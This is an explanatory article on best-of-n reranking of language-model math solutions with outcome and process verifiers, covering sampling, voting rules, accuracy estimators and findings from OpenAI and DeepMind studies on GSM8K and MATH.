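# Best-of-n reranking with outcome and process verifiers on mathematics benchmarks

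## How a solution is chosen from many samples

Best-of-n reranking is a method for getting more right answers from a language model without changing the model. A program asks the model for many solutions to a mathematics problem, often a hundred or more, and a second model scores each one for how likely it is to be correct. The program then submits the solution with the highest score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) gave the method the form that later work on mathematics has mostly kept.

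The generator is the language model that writes the solutions. A candidate is one complete solution, including its final answer, and n is the number of candidates for one problem. The verifier is the model that scores the candidates. Many papers call it a reward model, a term from reinforcement learning, where a similar model supplies the training signal.

Reranking leaves the generator unchanged. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) drew every solution from one fixed generator at each model size and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, because they were studying how to train a reliable verifier. The verifier, however, is itself a language model that must be trained on a large stock of labelled solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) classes this method among "post-training enhancements", improvements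 that come after the generator's own training. Verifiers can also steer a generator step by step while it writes, or supply the reward for training it further. Reranking is simpler than either because the generator finishes every solution before one is chosen.

### Sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling program turns those scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The temperature T sets how random the draw is:

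$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_m e^{z_m/T}}$$

At a temperature of T = 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities. Lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and at T = 0 the program always picks the top token. This is called greedy decoding, and it is no use for reranking because every run would give the same solution.

Too high a temperature makes individual solutions worse, though, so experimenters look for a middle value, which depends on n. Cobbe and colleagues chose by trial T = 0 for a single guess and T = 0.7 for a hundred. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern on programming problems. For a model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 with one sample and 0.8 with a hundred, where only one sample had to succeed and variety therefore mattered more than average quality.

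### The benchmarks and their grading

Cobbe and colleagues also built GSM8K, the easier of the two main benchmarks. It contains about 8,500 human-written word problems, with 1,319 reserved for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the question is how many each person gets (six). A bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Contractors re-solved the problems as a check, and Cobbe and colleagues estimated from their disagreements that under 2% contain a serious error or ambiguity.

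MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. One problem is to find how many different pairs of marbles Tom can pick from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones (seven). Another is to find the product of the real parts of the two solutions of x² + 2x = i, which is (1 − √2)/2. Models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Six university students, each given an hour and no calculator, got between 8 and 18 of 20 sampled problems right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% through size alone. Two years later, Lightman and colleagues reported 78.2% on 500 of the test problems, using a far stronger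 generator and a verifier to rerank its solutions.

On both GSM8K and MATH, a script checks only the final answer. Every GSM8K answer is an integer, so Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) could compare answers as strings in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. MATH solutions put the answer in a LaTeX box. The script extracts this answer and normalises it before checking it, so that 0.5 counts as 1/2, and missing units and the order of polynomial factors don't matter.

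Because the script ignores the reasoning, it also marks spurious solutions as correct, meaning those that reach the right number by wrong steps. To estimate how common these are, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, read 105 GSM8K solutions that had been marked correct, all from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The reasoning was sound in 96 and unsound in six. The other three were for a problem whose reference answer is wrong. The small model occasionally gave that wrong answer, while the 70-billion-parameter version never did in 10,000 attempts and was therefore marked as failing the problem. These results suggest that the final answer is a fair proxy for correctness on GSM8K, but they cover only one model on easy problems, and Lightman and colleagues thought that MATH arguably has a disproportionate number of spurious solutions.

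### Coverage

Suppose the generator solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of n independent candidates is correct is

$$1-(1-0.05)^n$$

which comes to 40% for ten candidates and over 99% for a hundred. Averaged over all the problems in a test set, this is the coverage, or pass@n: the share of problems for which at least one of n candidates is correct. No rule that picks one of the candidates can score higher, because on the remaining problems there is nothing right to pick.

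The gap between single-sample accuracy and that ceiling can be large. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, one model wrote a working program for 37.7% of the problems with a single sample, while at least one of a hundred samples worked for 77.5%. Choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, which is less than a fifth of the possible gain. Brown and colleagues divide the task into coverage, which is generating a correct candidate, and precision, which is identifying it.

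Coverage can also overstate the ability of a weak generator. Pythia-160M, a tiny language model, solves 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample, yet Brown and colleagues measured a coverage of 57% with 10,000. Some of that coverage probably comes from lucky guesses, because many MATH answers are small whole numbers, and a lucky guess contains no sound reasoning for a verifier to recognise.

### Three selection rules

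Write $a_i$ for the final answer of candidate i and $s_i$ for its verifier score. Majority voting ignores the scores and submits the most common answer:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting, also called self-consistency, for language models that write out their reasoning. They hypothesized that different sound lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples per problem, GSM8K accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for Google's PaLM-540B and from 60.1% to 78.0% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002. UL2-20B, a much weaker generator, gained less, going from 4.1% to 7.3%. Because voting needs no second model or labels, a verifier has to beat it on the same candidates to justify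 the extra model and labels. Voting cannot select the right answer, however, when a wrong one appears more often among the samples.

Wang and colleagues measured these gains against greedy decoding, which is often a little more accurate than a single solution sampled at a nonzero temperature. On AQuA, another set of word problems, UL2-20B scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and about 19.7% with a single sample. A paper that measures its gain against the average candidate will therefore tend to report a larger gain.

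Wang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the probability the generator had assigned to the solution, corrected for length. With this weighting, PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than with the plain vote. The generator gave its right and wrong solutions nearly the same probability, which Wang and colleagues thought was why earlier researchers had trained separate models to rank solutions.

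With a verifier, the simplest rule is best-of-n, which submits the candidate with the highest score:

$$\hat\imath = \arg\max_i s_i$$

Weighted voting combines the two ideas. It adds up the scores by final answer and submits the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} s_i$$

To show a full solution rather than just a number, Uesato and colleagues take the highest-scoring candidate among those with the winning answer. Weighted voting reduces to majority voting if the verifier gives every candidate the same score. Both kinds of voting need a script that can tell when two answers are the same, but best-of-n does not, so it would work just as well on essays.

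An invented problem shows how the rules can part ways. Pencils come in packs of 12, and a pack costs 3 dollars. A teacher needs 30 pencils and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? She has to buy three packs for 9 dollars, so the answer is 11. Suppose the generator writes these eight candidates:

| Candidate | What the solution does | Final answer | Verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
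| 1 | Buys two packs | 14 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Buys three packs | 11 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Buys two packs | 14 | 0.20 |
| 4 | Buys three packs, gives the cost instead of the change | 9 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Buys three packs | 11 | 0.70 |
| 6 | Buys two packs | 14 | 0.25 |
| 7 | Buys three packs | 11 | 0.60 |
| 8 | Buys two packs | 14 | 0.15 |

Majority voting selects 14, which has four votes against three for 11 and one for 9. Best-of-n selects 9, the answer from candidate 4, which has the highest score. Weighted voting selects 11, the correct answer, because its total score is 2.10, against 0.95 for 9 and 0.90 for 14. Candidate 4 is an adversarial solution, meaning a wrong candidate that the verifier scores above the correct ones. Its arithmetic is correct, but it answers a different question, which a verifier could plausibly miss.

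The scores in this example are invented, so it doesn't show which rule is better in general. If candidate 4 had scored 0.75, best-of-n would have picked candidate 2 and also been correct. If the four two-pack solutions had each scored 0.60, their total would have been 2.40 and weighted voting would have chosen 14 instead. How the rules compare in practice depends on how often real verifiers make each kind of error.

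### Outcome and process verifiers

Verifiers differ mainly in the labels they learn from. An outcome verifier (ORM, for outcome-supervised reward model) is trained only on whether each solution reached the right answer. The grading script produces these labels with almost no effort, but it also accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A process verifier (PRM) is trained on a label for each step, so the training data identify where a wrong solution makes its first mistake. Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues both used human annotators to label the steps. Reranking requires one score per candidate, but a process verifier scores every step, so Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to estimate the probability that the whole solution is free of error.

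### Estimating accuracy at smaller n

Experimenters usually want to plot accuracy at 1, 2, 4, 8 candidates and so on. Sampling afresh for every point would be wasteful, so they draw one large pool of N candidates per problem and use it to estimate the accuracy with only k of them.

For coverage, Chen and colleagues gave the formula that has become standard. If c of the N candidates are correct, the chance that k of them, drawn without replacement, include a correct one is

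$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of k-sized subsets that contain only wrong candidates. In the pencil problem, N is 8 and c is 3, so pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or 0.64. Chen and colleagues showed that calculating pass@2 from the success rate 3/8, as 1 − (5/8)², gives a biased estimate. The result, 0.61 here, is too low on average because the method amounts to drawing with replacement, so the second draw may repeat the first.

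The same reasoning works for best-of-k, with the difference that the order of the scores now matters. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, sort the N candidates by verifier score from the highest down and write $\alpha_i$ = 1 if the candidate in position i is correct and 0 if it is not, with positions starting at 0. Then

$$\text{Best-of-}k = \sum_{i=0}^{N-k} \alpha_i\,\frac{\binom{N-1-i}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

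The candidate in position i is selected from a draw of k exactly when the draw includes it and the other k − 1 candidates come from the N − i − 1 below it. The numerator is the number of such draws, the denominator is the number of all possible draws, and the factor $\alpha_i$ keeps only the draws in which the selected candidate is correct.

In one worked example, N = 10 and k = 4, and the candidates' correctness, from highest verifier score to lowest, is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. There are 210 ways to draw four candidates. The top candidate has the highest score in 84 of these draws, and the correct candidates ranked third, fourth and sixth have the highest score in 35, 20 and 4. The correct candidate ranked eighth is never selected, because only two candidates rank below it. Best-of-4 accuracy is therefore (84 + 35 + 20 + 4)/210 = 0.68. A random pick would be right half the time, and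 pass@4, the chance that at least one of the four is correct, is 0.98. Selecting by verifier score therefore gains somewhat over a third of the difference between the two.

The formula assumes that no two candidates have the same score. The example breaks this assumption, since the candidates in positions 4 and 5 both score 0.2 and only one of them is correct. Swapping them would raise best-of-4 to 0.71. Exact ties should be rare with real-valued scores, but a verifier that gives coarse scores would need a rule for breaking them.

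Before this formula, researchers usually drew random subsets, reranked each and averaged the results. Hosseini and colleagues compared the two methods, repeating the older one 32 times, and the formula produced a similar curve without the random fluctuations. At k = 1, the scores have no effect, and best-of-1 equals the generator's pass@1.

### Sampling error

The formula removes the noise that comes from picking subsets. It does nothing about the luck of which problems are in the test, and that is often the larger source of error. If a system solves a share p of all problems of a certain kind, its measured accuracy on m of them has a standard error of

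$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

At 78% accuracy on 500 problems, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, so the 78.2% that Lightman and colleagues reported has a 95% confidence interval of about 74.6% to 81.8%. At the same accuracy, the standard error would be 1.1 points on the full GSM8K test set and 3.7 points on the 128 problems that Brown and colleagues used from each benchmark.

The error bars in these papers often show how much a result would change with new candidate solutions to the same problems. Wang and colleagues reported standard deviations over ten runs, at most half a point on the arithmetic tasks, and Lightman and colleagues plotted the variation across subsamples of the 1,860 solutions they had for each problem. A reader who treats these error bars as the total uncertainty will be too confident about how the method would do on new problems.

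Two selection rules can be compared more precisely than the 1.9 points might suggest if both work on the same problems and the same candidates, because only the problems on which they disagree affect the difference. If rule A alone is right on 25 of the 500 problems and rule B alone on 15, the difference is 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. With two separate sets of 500 problems, the standard error would be 2.6 points. Even so, a 2-point lead on 500 problems is weak evidence that one rule is better.

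## OpenAI's outcome verifier on grade-school problems (2021)

Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the human-written GSM8K solutions. Larger models did better, but if the trend continued, a model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the test problems, and the largest GPT-3 has 1.75 × 10¹¹. To reach 80% through more data instead, the largest model would probably need at least a hundred times as many training problems.

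The OpenAI researchers attributed language models' failures on math problems to the way the models generate text. A model has no mechanism for correcting itself, so an early mistake tends to spoil the rest of the solution. Reranking tolerates mistakes much better because only one of a hundred candidates has to be free of them, provided the verifier can identify it.

Most of the experiments used the 175-billion-parameter model, which gave the best results, and a 6-billion-parameter model, which was more convenient for research. All the models had a calculator. The training solutions mark each calculation, and when a model writes the same marking at test time, a short program computes the result and inserts it. The models also had to write out their working. When Cobbe and colleagues trained the smaller model to give only the final answer, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

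### Training the generator and the verifier

The recipe runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model on the training problems for two epochs, meaning two passes through the data. This model is the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions from it for each of the roughly 7,500 training problems, at a temperature of 0.7.
3. Label each solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
4. Train the verifier for one epoch on these 750,000 or so labelled solutions.

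Two epochs is short compared with the 20 that Cobbe and colleagues used for the fine-tuning baseline, which gets a single guess per problem. In a longer run with the 6-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of a single guess kept rising slowly over 100 epochs, but coverage at 100 samples peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped. It dropped because a model that sees the same solutions repeatedly becomes overconfident, and its hundred samples start to look alike.

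A hypothetical example shows why that matters for reranking. Suppose generator A always solves the same 40 problems out of 100, while generator B has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 problems and never solves the other 40. A is better with one guess, at 40% against 30%, but with a hundred guesses B solves practically all of its 60 problems at least once. A still solves only 40, so no verifier can raise its score above 40%. Longer training would presumably also lead the generator to memorise many of the training solutions, leaving the verifier few mistakes to learn from.

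The verifier starts as a copy of the generator. Starting it from the original GPT-3 model worked slightly less well, perhaps because the copy already knows how this particular generator writes. To turn a language model into a scorer, Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token in the vocabulary and used the model's raw score for that token, after rescaling it with two trainable numbers, a gain g and a bias b. If $z_t$ is the raw score after token t of the solution, the verifier's output at that point is

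$$v_t = g\,z_t + b$$

Training pushes $v_t$ towards the label y, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, by minimising the squared difference. The loss has another part as well, the ordinary language-modelling loss, which rewards the model for predicting the next token of a solution:

$$L = \sum_t (v_t - y)^2 + L_{\text{LM}}$$

The sum covers only the solution's tokens, not the question's. Cobbe and colleagues gave the two parts of the loss equal weight and trained on equal amounts of data for each, so each human-written solution appeared about a hundred times. (Hosseini and colleagues, who later reused the recipe, describe the language-modelling part slightly differently, as learning to predict the sampled solutions.) The verifier performed better with the language-modelling loss than when trained on correctness alone. Cobbe and colleagues found this intuitive, since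 a better model of how solutions read should help the verifier tell them apart. Cross-entropy, another common loss for yes-or-no labels, did about as well as squared error, and a sampling temperature of 1.0 did about as well as 0.7.

### What the verifier added

With 100 candidates per problem and a verifier of the same size, the 175-billion-parameter model solved about 55% of the test problems, compared with about 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. These figures come from Wang and colleagues' table of earlier results. Cobbe and colleagues presented the results as a chart, and later papers give slightly different values. *Solving Math Word Problems via Cooperative Reasoning induced Language Models* (2022), for instance, gives 57.0% with the verifier. The standard error from the choice of test problems is about 1.4 points, far too small to explain a gain of around 20 points, although the verifier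 result comes from a single run.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the system was nearly twice as accurate as a fine-tuned GPT-3. OpenAI also reported that a small sample of 9-to-12-year-olds scored 60% on a test of GSM8K problems, while the system scored 55% on the same problems.

The 6-billion-parameter model also gained from a verifier, slightly outperforming the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain with a 30-fold increase in model size (175 divided by 6 is 29), though the lead was small enough that "about as accurate" would be a safer reading. The comparison also counts only parameters, not the computation used per problem. The small generator writes 100 solutions and an equally small verifier reads all of them, while the large model writes one. If computation is estimated roughly as parameters multiplied by tokens, the reranked system uses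 about seven times as much, but it runs on much smaller hardware.

Because the baseline is a single greedy solution, the 20-point gain includes whatever a majority vote over the same hundred candidates would have added. Voting became a standard comparison only after Wang and colleagues published it the following year. By then, a larger model had reached a similar score without a verifier. *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (Wei and Zhou, 2022) reported 58% for Google's PaLM-540B, which was given a few worked examples in its prompt and was not fine-tuned on GSM8K. Like the GPT-3 models, it used a calculator. PaLM is a different model with three times as many parameters, so we can infer little from its score about how much the verifier helped GPT-3.

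The gain also depended on having enough training problems. With a small training set, verification was no better than fine-tuning, which OpenAI attributed to the verifier memorising the final answers. Each training problem came with a hundred solutions, and all the correct ones ended in the same number. A verifier that learns "six" for the problem about Beth's cookies can label all hundred without judging any reasoning, but that answer doesn't help with a new problem. Memorising is easy with a few hundred problems and gets harder as the number grows. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer problems than the 6-billion-parameter ones to overtake fine-tuning. Cobbe and colleagues expected verification to keep gaining more from additional data than fine-tuning would, but this was an extrapolation from results on at most 7,500 problems.

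### Scoring every token

Cobbe and colleagues distinguish a solution-level verifier, which gives one score after reading the whole solution, from a token-level verifier, which makes a prediction after every token, as in the formula for $v_t$ above. They used the token-level verifier by default. Both are trained on the same labels, which apply to whole solutions. Every token of a solution with a wrong final answer is labeled 0, including the tokens before the first mistake, so the labels don't indicate where the mistake is. A token-level verifier trained this way is therefore an outcome verifier, even though it produces a score at each step.

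Under squared error, the best possible prediction at token t is the share of solutions with the same beginning that end up correct:

$$v_t^{*} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{problem, first } t \text{ tokens})$$

If the generator reaches the right answer from a half-finished solution three times in ten, the ideal score at that point is 0.3. Predicting this score is harder and noisier than judging a finished solution, and the token-level verifier learned more slowly at first. But it ended up better, and was still improving late in training, when the solution-level verifier had begun to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that predicting at every token pushes the verifier to judge the reasoning, whereas a solution-level verifier can rely on memorised answers.

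Cobbe and colleagues also tested dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting. It switches off a random part of the network's internal signals at each training step, here 20%, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one. GPT-3 was originally trained without dropout, so they first gave the models some additional pretraining with it. Solution-level verifiers then improved greatly, reaching roughly the level of token-level verifiers, which gained only slightly. Much of the advantage of token-level scoring therefore seems to have come from preventing overfitting. Dropout also significantly improved the fine-tuning baseline.

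In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) also found that labelling every token consistently worked better than labelling only the whole sequence, using much smaller models that write their solutions as Python programs. Training all of the verifier's parameters worked far better than training only the added scoring layer.

Token-level scores have the practical advantage that a person can inspect them. Cobbe and colleagues coloured the tokens of five hand-picked solutions according to the scores from a 175-billion-parameter verifier. In one correct solution, the score starts out uncertain and rises. In another solution, the generator gives the total of a shopping bill as 64 dollars instead of 64 + 16 + 8 = 88 dollars, and the score, which was already falling, then settles firmly on "incorrect".

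### Large generators and small verifiers

In most experiments the generator and the verifier were the same size. When Cobbe and colleagues varied the two sizes separately, a large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. This is partly because a larger generator raises both coverage and the share of correct candidates, which makes the verifier's choice easier, while a larger verifier changes neither.

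The more surprising result was that a verifier could do well even when it was much smaller than the generator. If it were checking solutions by redoing the reasoning, a model too weak to solve the problems should have been of little use. Cobbe and colleagues inferred that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" to separate a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones, but they don't say what the heuristics are. A verifier might, for example, lower its score when a solution leaves a number from the problem unused, which would catch many errors without any understanding of the story.

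The five hand-picked examples give mixed evidence about whether the verifier judges a solution's reasoning. It rejected one correct solution, possibly because the problem contained both "4 times" and "4 potatoes". It accepted a wrong one in which the generator had subtracted 400 from the price of a diamond jewel when the problem meant a gold one. Every number in that solution has a plausible source, and only the link between the number and the object is wrong. In another example, the generator reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and the verifier gave the solution a low score even though its training labels had counted such solutions as correct, so it was responding to something other than the final answer. Five chosen examples can't establish how often the verifier makes such errors or detects faulty reasoning.

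Liu and colleagues repeated the size comparison and got the opposite result. They trained generators with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each on 12.3 million synthetic problems with solutions by GPT-3.5. For each generator, they trained verifiers of all three sizes on its attempts at the GSM8K training problems, then used each verifier to pick the best of 48 candidates. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the GSM8K test set.

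| Generator | No verifier (one solution) | 125M verifier | 350M verifier | 1.3B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 63.1 | 68.9 | 67.3 | 76.1 |
| 350M | 65.9 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 79.2 |
| 1.3B | 68.2 | 71.7 | 78.3 | 81.5 |

The smallest generator with the largest verifier reached 76.1%, and the largest generator with the smallest verifier reached 71.7%. On SVAMP, an easier set of a thousand word problems, the same two pairs scored 74.1% and 72.2%, a difference too small to mean much. The pattern surprised Liu and colleagues, because they too had expected checking to be easier than solving.

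The two findings may be compatible. In *TinyGSM*, synthetic data had brought even the smallest generator to 63.1%, 5.1 points behind the largest, so making the generator ten times larger helped little. The two main GPT-3 models were much further apart after fine-tuning, at about 21% and 35%. One possible explanation, which neither group tested directly, is that extra parameters help most in whichever model, generator or verifier, is limiting the system's accuracy. The *TinyGSM* solutions are also programs, so a Python interpreter does the arithmetic and the verifier has to detect a different mix of errors.

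Liu and colleagues found some evidence that the verifier used coarse heuristics. They coloured the tokens of three solutions by score, and in two of them the scores rose and fell where a person would expect. In the third, the final verdict was right but the scores along the way made little sense. They concluded that the verifier was relying on patterns particular to the generator's style, which might not carry over to other text. The patterns did carry over to a closely related generator. A 350-million-parameter verifier trained on solutions from the 350-million-parameter generator brought the 1.3-billion-parameter generator to 78.1%, almost the same as the 78.3% from a verifier trained for that generator. More varied training data also helped. Accuracy was 81.5% when the verifier's training solutions came from three stages of the generator's training, compared with 78.9% when they came from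 a single stage.

### A ranker that shares the generator's network

At about the same time as OpenAI, Shen, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Generate & Rank*, developed a similar method for problems whose solution is a single formula. For example, if 12 workers finish a project in 25 days and the problem asks how many workers would finish it in 20, the model has to produce 25 × 12 / 20. The model generates ten formulas by beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial outputs at each step, and a ranker picks the highest-scoring one. The generator and the ranker are the same network, a multilingual language model called mBART, with a small classifier added for the ranking.

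On Math23K, a set of about 23,000 Chinese word problems, the method raised accuracy from 80.8% to 85.4%. Part of the gain came from training on both tasks at once, which improved the generator to 83.4% without any ranking. Shen and colleagues also tried training the generator first and a separate ranker afterwards, which is closer to reranking with a frozen generator. This scored 83.2%, 2.4 points above plain mBART.

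Cobbe and colleagues kept their generator and verifier separate to stop the generator from overfitting, though they thought combining them should be possible in principle. Sharing one model may have done no harm in *Generate & Rank* because its ten formulas came from a beam search, which doesn't depend on random variety the way sampling a hundred solutions does. Both groups agree that training a model to write solutions makes it better at ranking them, as the extra language-modelling loss did for OpenAI's verifier.

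Shen and colleagues also tested which wrong answers to use when training a ranker. Formulas drawn at random from the training data gave at most 75.2% accuracy, worse than using no ranker. The generator's own wrong formulas raised accuracy to 84.2%, and adding correct formulas that a program had slightly altered, for instance by swapping two numbers or deleting one, raised it to 85.4%. These results required refreshing the examples at every epoch. Without that, the best accuracy was 83.2%. Apparently, a ranker needs training on the kinds of mistakes it will later have to score, and random formulas are too obviously wrong to help much.

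Reranking helped most on long formulas. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points on problems with one operation and by 17.6 points on problems with five, though five-operation problems make up only 3.4% of the test set. The generator has more chances to make a mistake in a longer formula, so it makes sense that choosing among several attempts would help most there.

### More than a hundred candidates

Cobbe and colleagues settled on 100 candidates per problem because that number gave most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation. They also tried much larger numbers with the 6-billion-parameter models, using the verifier trained on 100 solutions per problem. Accuracy rose up to 400 candidates and then started to fall.

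This appears to be the earliest report of such a reversal in reranking for mathematics. Adding candidates can't reduce coverage, so the loss must come from selection. Cobbe and colleagues attribute it to adversarial solutions, which a larger search is more likely to find. The accuracy curve can't confirm this directly because it doesn't show which solutions the verifier selected at large n. The curve also comes from one pair of models on one benchmark, and there is no reason to expect the turning point to be at 400 candidates elsewhere.

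A partial remedy was to rank the candidates by verifier score, keep the top k and submit the most common answer among them. This is best-of-n when k = 1 and majority voting when k = n. In the invented pencil problem, where the right answer was 11, best-of-n chose 9 and majority voting chose 14. The top three candidates have the answers 9, 11 and 11, so a vote among them gives 11. Voting among the top four, five or six also gives 11, but among the top seven, 11 and 14 are tied.

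With 100 candidates, Cobbe and colleagues found it best to let only the top 3 to 5 vote. With 3,200, the best number was about 30, or roughly 1% of the pool. Under this method, a top-ranked wrong solution can't win unless other voters share its answer, and the cutoff excludes the many low-scoring candidates that could outvote a rare correct answer. Unlike weighted voting, the method requires choosing the number of voters, k, and the best k changes with n. Cobbe and colleagues chose k using accuracy on the test problems, which makes the voting results at those values slightly optimistic.

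## DeepMind's comparison of step labels and answer labels (2022)

OpenAI trained its verifier only on whether final answers were correct. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested what a verifier gains from labels on individual steps. They trained one verifier on answer labels and one on step labels, used each to rerank the same generator's solutions to GSM8K problems, and paid people to read the reasoning in the top-ranked solutions.

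The DeepMind researchers cared about the reasoning for its own sake. A tutoring program with an answer key can automatically discard wrong answers, but a correct answer with a faulty explanation would still reach the student.

### Training the two verifiers

Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on the human-written GSM8K solutions to serve as the generator. They stopped when the loss on held-out problems began to rise, after slightly more than two epochs, close to the two that Cobbe and colleagues had chosen. At test time they sampled 96 solutions per problem at a temperature of 1.0.

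Each solution has one step per line, and the last line gives the answer. After every line, a verifier predicts either "correct" or "incorrect". In the outcome verifier's training data, every line has the label of the whole solution, as in OpenAI's recipe. Sampling 96 solutions for each of 7,118 training problems gives about 680,000 labelled solutions without new human work.

Human raters produced the step labels. A rater saw the problem, the reference solution and the generator's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A major mistake was a step that stated something false or that had to be undone to reach the correct solution. Steps before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later steps counted as incorrect.

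To qualify, raters had to find the first mistake in at least three of four test solutions on which three of the authors had agreed. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed. Four of the 21 then disagreed too often with other raters, so Uesato and colleagues removed their work. The remaining raters agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time, but this figure is slightly inflated because the same problems were used to identify the unreliable raters. The final training set had 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels. To make the most of a small budget, Uesato and colleagues gave raters only problems where a majority vote had produced the wrong answer.

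Because 1,560 solutions are very few for a model of this size, the process verifier started as a copy of the finished outcome verifier, and training then continued on the step labels at a much lower learning rate. The process verifier therefore learned from both kinds of label, so the experiment measures how much a small number of step labels adds to a very large number of answer labels. It does not address the broader question of whether step labels are better.

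### Errors in the final answer

In this study, "reranking" means weighted voting. With the supervised generator, this lowered error by about 1 percentage point compared with taking the top-scored solution.

The generator got 41.1% of the test problems wrong with one greedy solution. Majority voting over 96 samples reduced the error to 22.3%, weighted voting with the outcome verifier to 14.8%, and weighted voting with the process verifier to 14.1%.

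These results include a comparison with voting, which OpenAI's did not. The outcome verifier scored 26.3 points higher than a greedy solution, while plain voting scored 18.8 points higher. The verifier's advantage over voting was therefore 7.5 points, or about 99 of the 1,319 test problems. That is roughly five standard errors, so the verifier clearly beat voting here. Uesato and colleagues also tested six other generators, trained in different ways, and on all seven a verifier removed between 27% and 37% of the errors that remained after voting.

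The two verifiers differ by only 0.7 points, about nine problems, while each figure has a standard error of nearly a full point. A paired comparison on the same problems would be more sensitive, but even then a nine-problem difference would be convincing only if the verifiers had disagreed on no more than about 22 problems. A third verifier, whose step labels came from a string-matching rule by Li and colleagues instead of from people, had an error of 15.9%. Lightman and colleagues, who found a clear advantage for step labels on MATH a year later, think DeepMind had too few step labels for the advantage to show.

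Choosing among continuations at every step worked less well than choosing among finished solutions. Sampling 96 continuations of each step and keeping the one with the highest score raised the error rate by about 1 percentage point with the process verifier and 3 with the outcome verifier. The first author read some of the failures and found that all 96 continuations often made the same mistake. Complete solutions vary more because small differences in the early lines lead to different later lines.

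The verifiers' advantage over majority voting mostly disappeared on problems unlike their training data. Uesato and colleagues tested the GSM8K-trained models on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, after converting most of the LaTeX to plain text. The error was 67.6% with majority voting, 65.4% with the outcome verifier and 67.7% with the process verifier, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. The generator was also far weaker on these problems, and the study doesn't separate the effect of weaker candidate solutions from the effect of using a verifier outside its training data.

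### Wrong reasoning behind right answers

The study's other measure is reasoning error, which the paper calls trace error. It is the share of correctly answered problems whose selected solution contains at least one wrong step. For each system, two raters checked the solutions to 200 correctly answered problems. The main figure averages the two raters' verdicts, and the range runs from the share of solutions that both raters faulted to the share that at least one faulted.

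| Selection rule (supervised generator) | Reasoning error (%) | Both raters found a mistake (%) | At least one rater did (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 11.4 | 4.8 | 18.0 |
| Weighted voting, outcome verifier | 4.4 | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| Weighted voting, process verifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

Majority voting selects only an answer, so the program then picks a random solution that reaches it, whereas weighted voting picks the highest-scoring one. Much of the improvement probably comes from this choice of solution, which doesn't affect the final answer.

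The drop from 11.4% to 4.4% is about two and a half standard errors, counting only the sampling error from the choice of 200 problems the raters saw. The two verifiers differ by 0.9 points, or about two solutions in 200, which is too small a difference to show that either is better.

Disagreement between the raters is a larger source of doubt. They agreed on 87% of the solutions, but because nearly all of these solutions were sound, two people marking errors at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 80%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was only 0.34. A solution with a wrong final answer usually contains an obvious bad step, but when the answer is right, whether a clumsy step counts as a mistake can be a matter of taste.

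Five examples, picked at random from a generator with a higher reasoning error, show how varied these cases are. In one, a boat takes on 0.2 litres of water per foot for 80 feet. The solution calculates this as 1.6 litres, but its final line gives the correct answer, 16. Another solution gives the number of boys in a classroom as 3 for most of the working, then as the correct 30 at the end. A rater marked a third solution as a mistake, though its only flaw was a blank line before the answer. Uesato and colleagues write that they would have accepted it.

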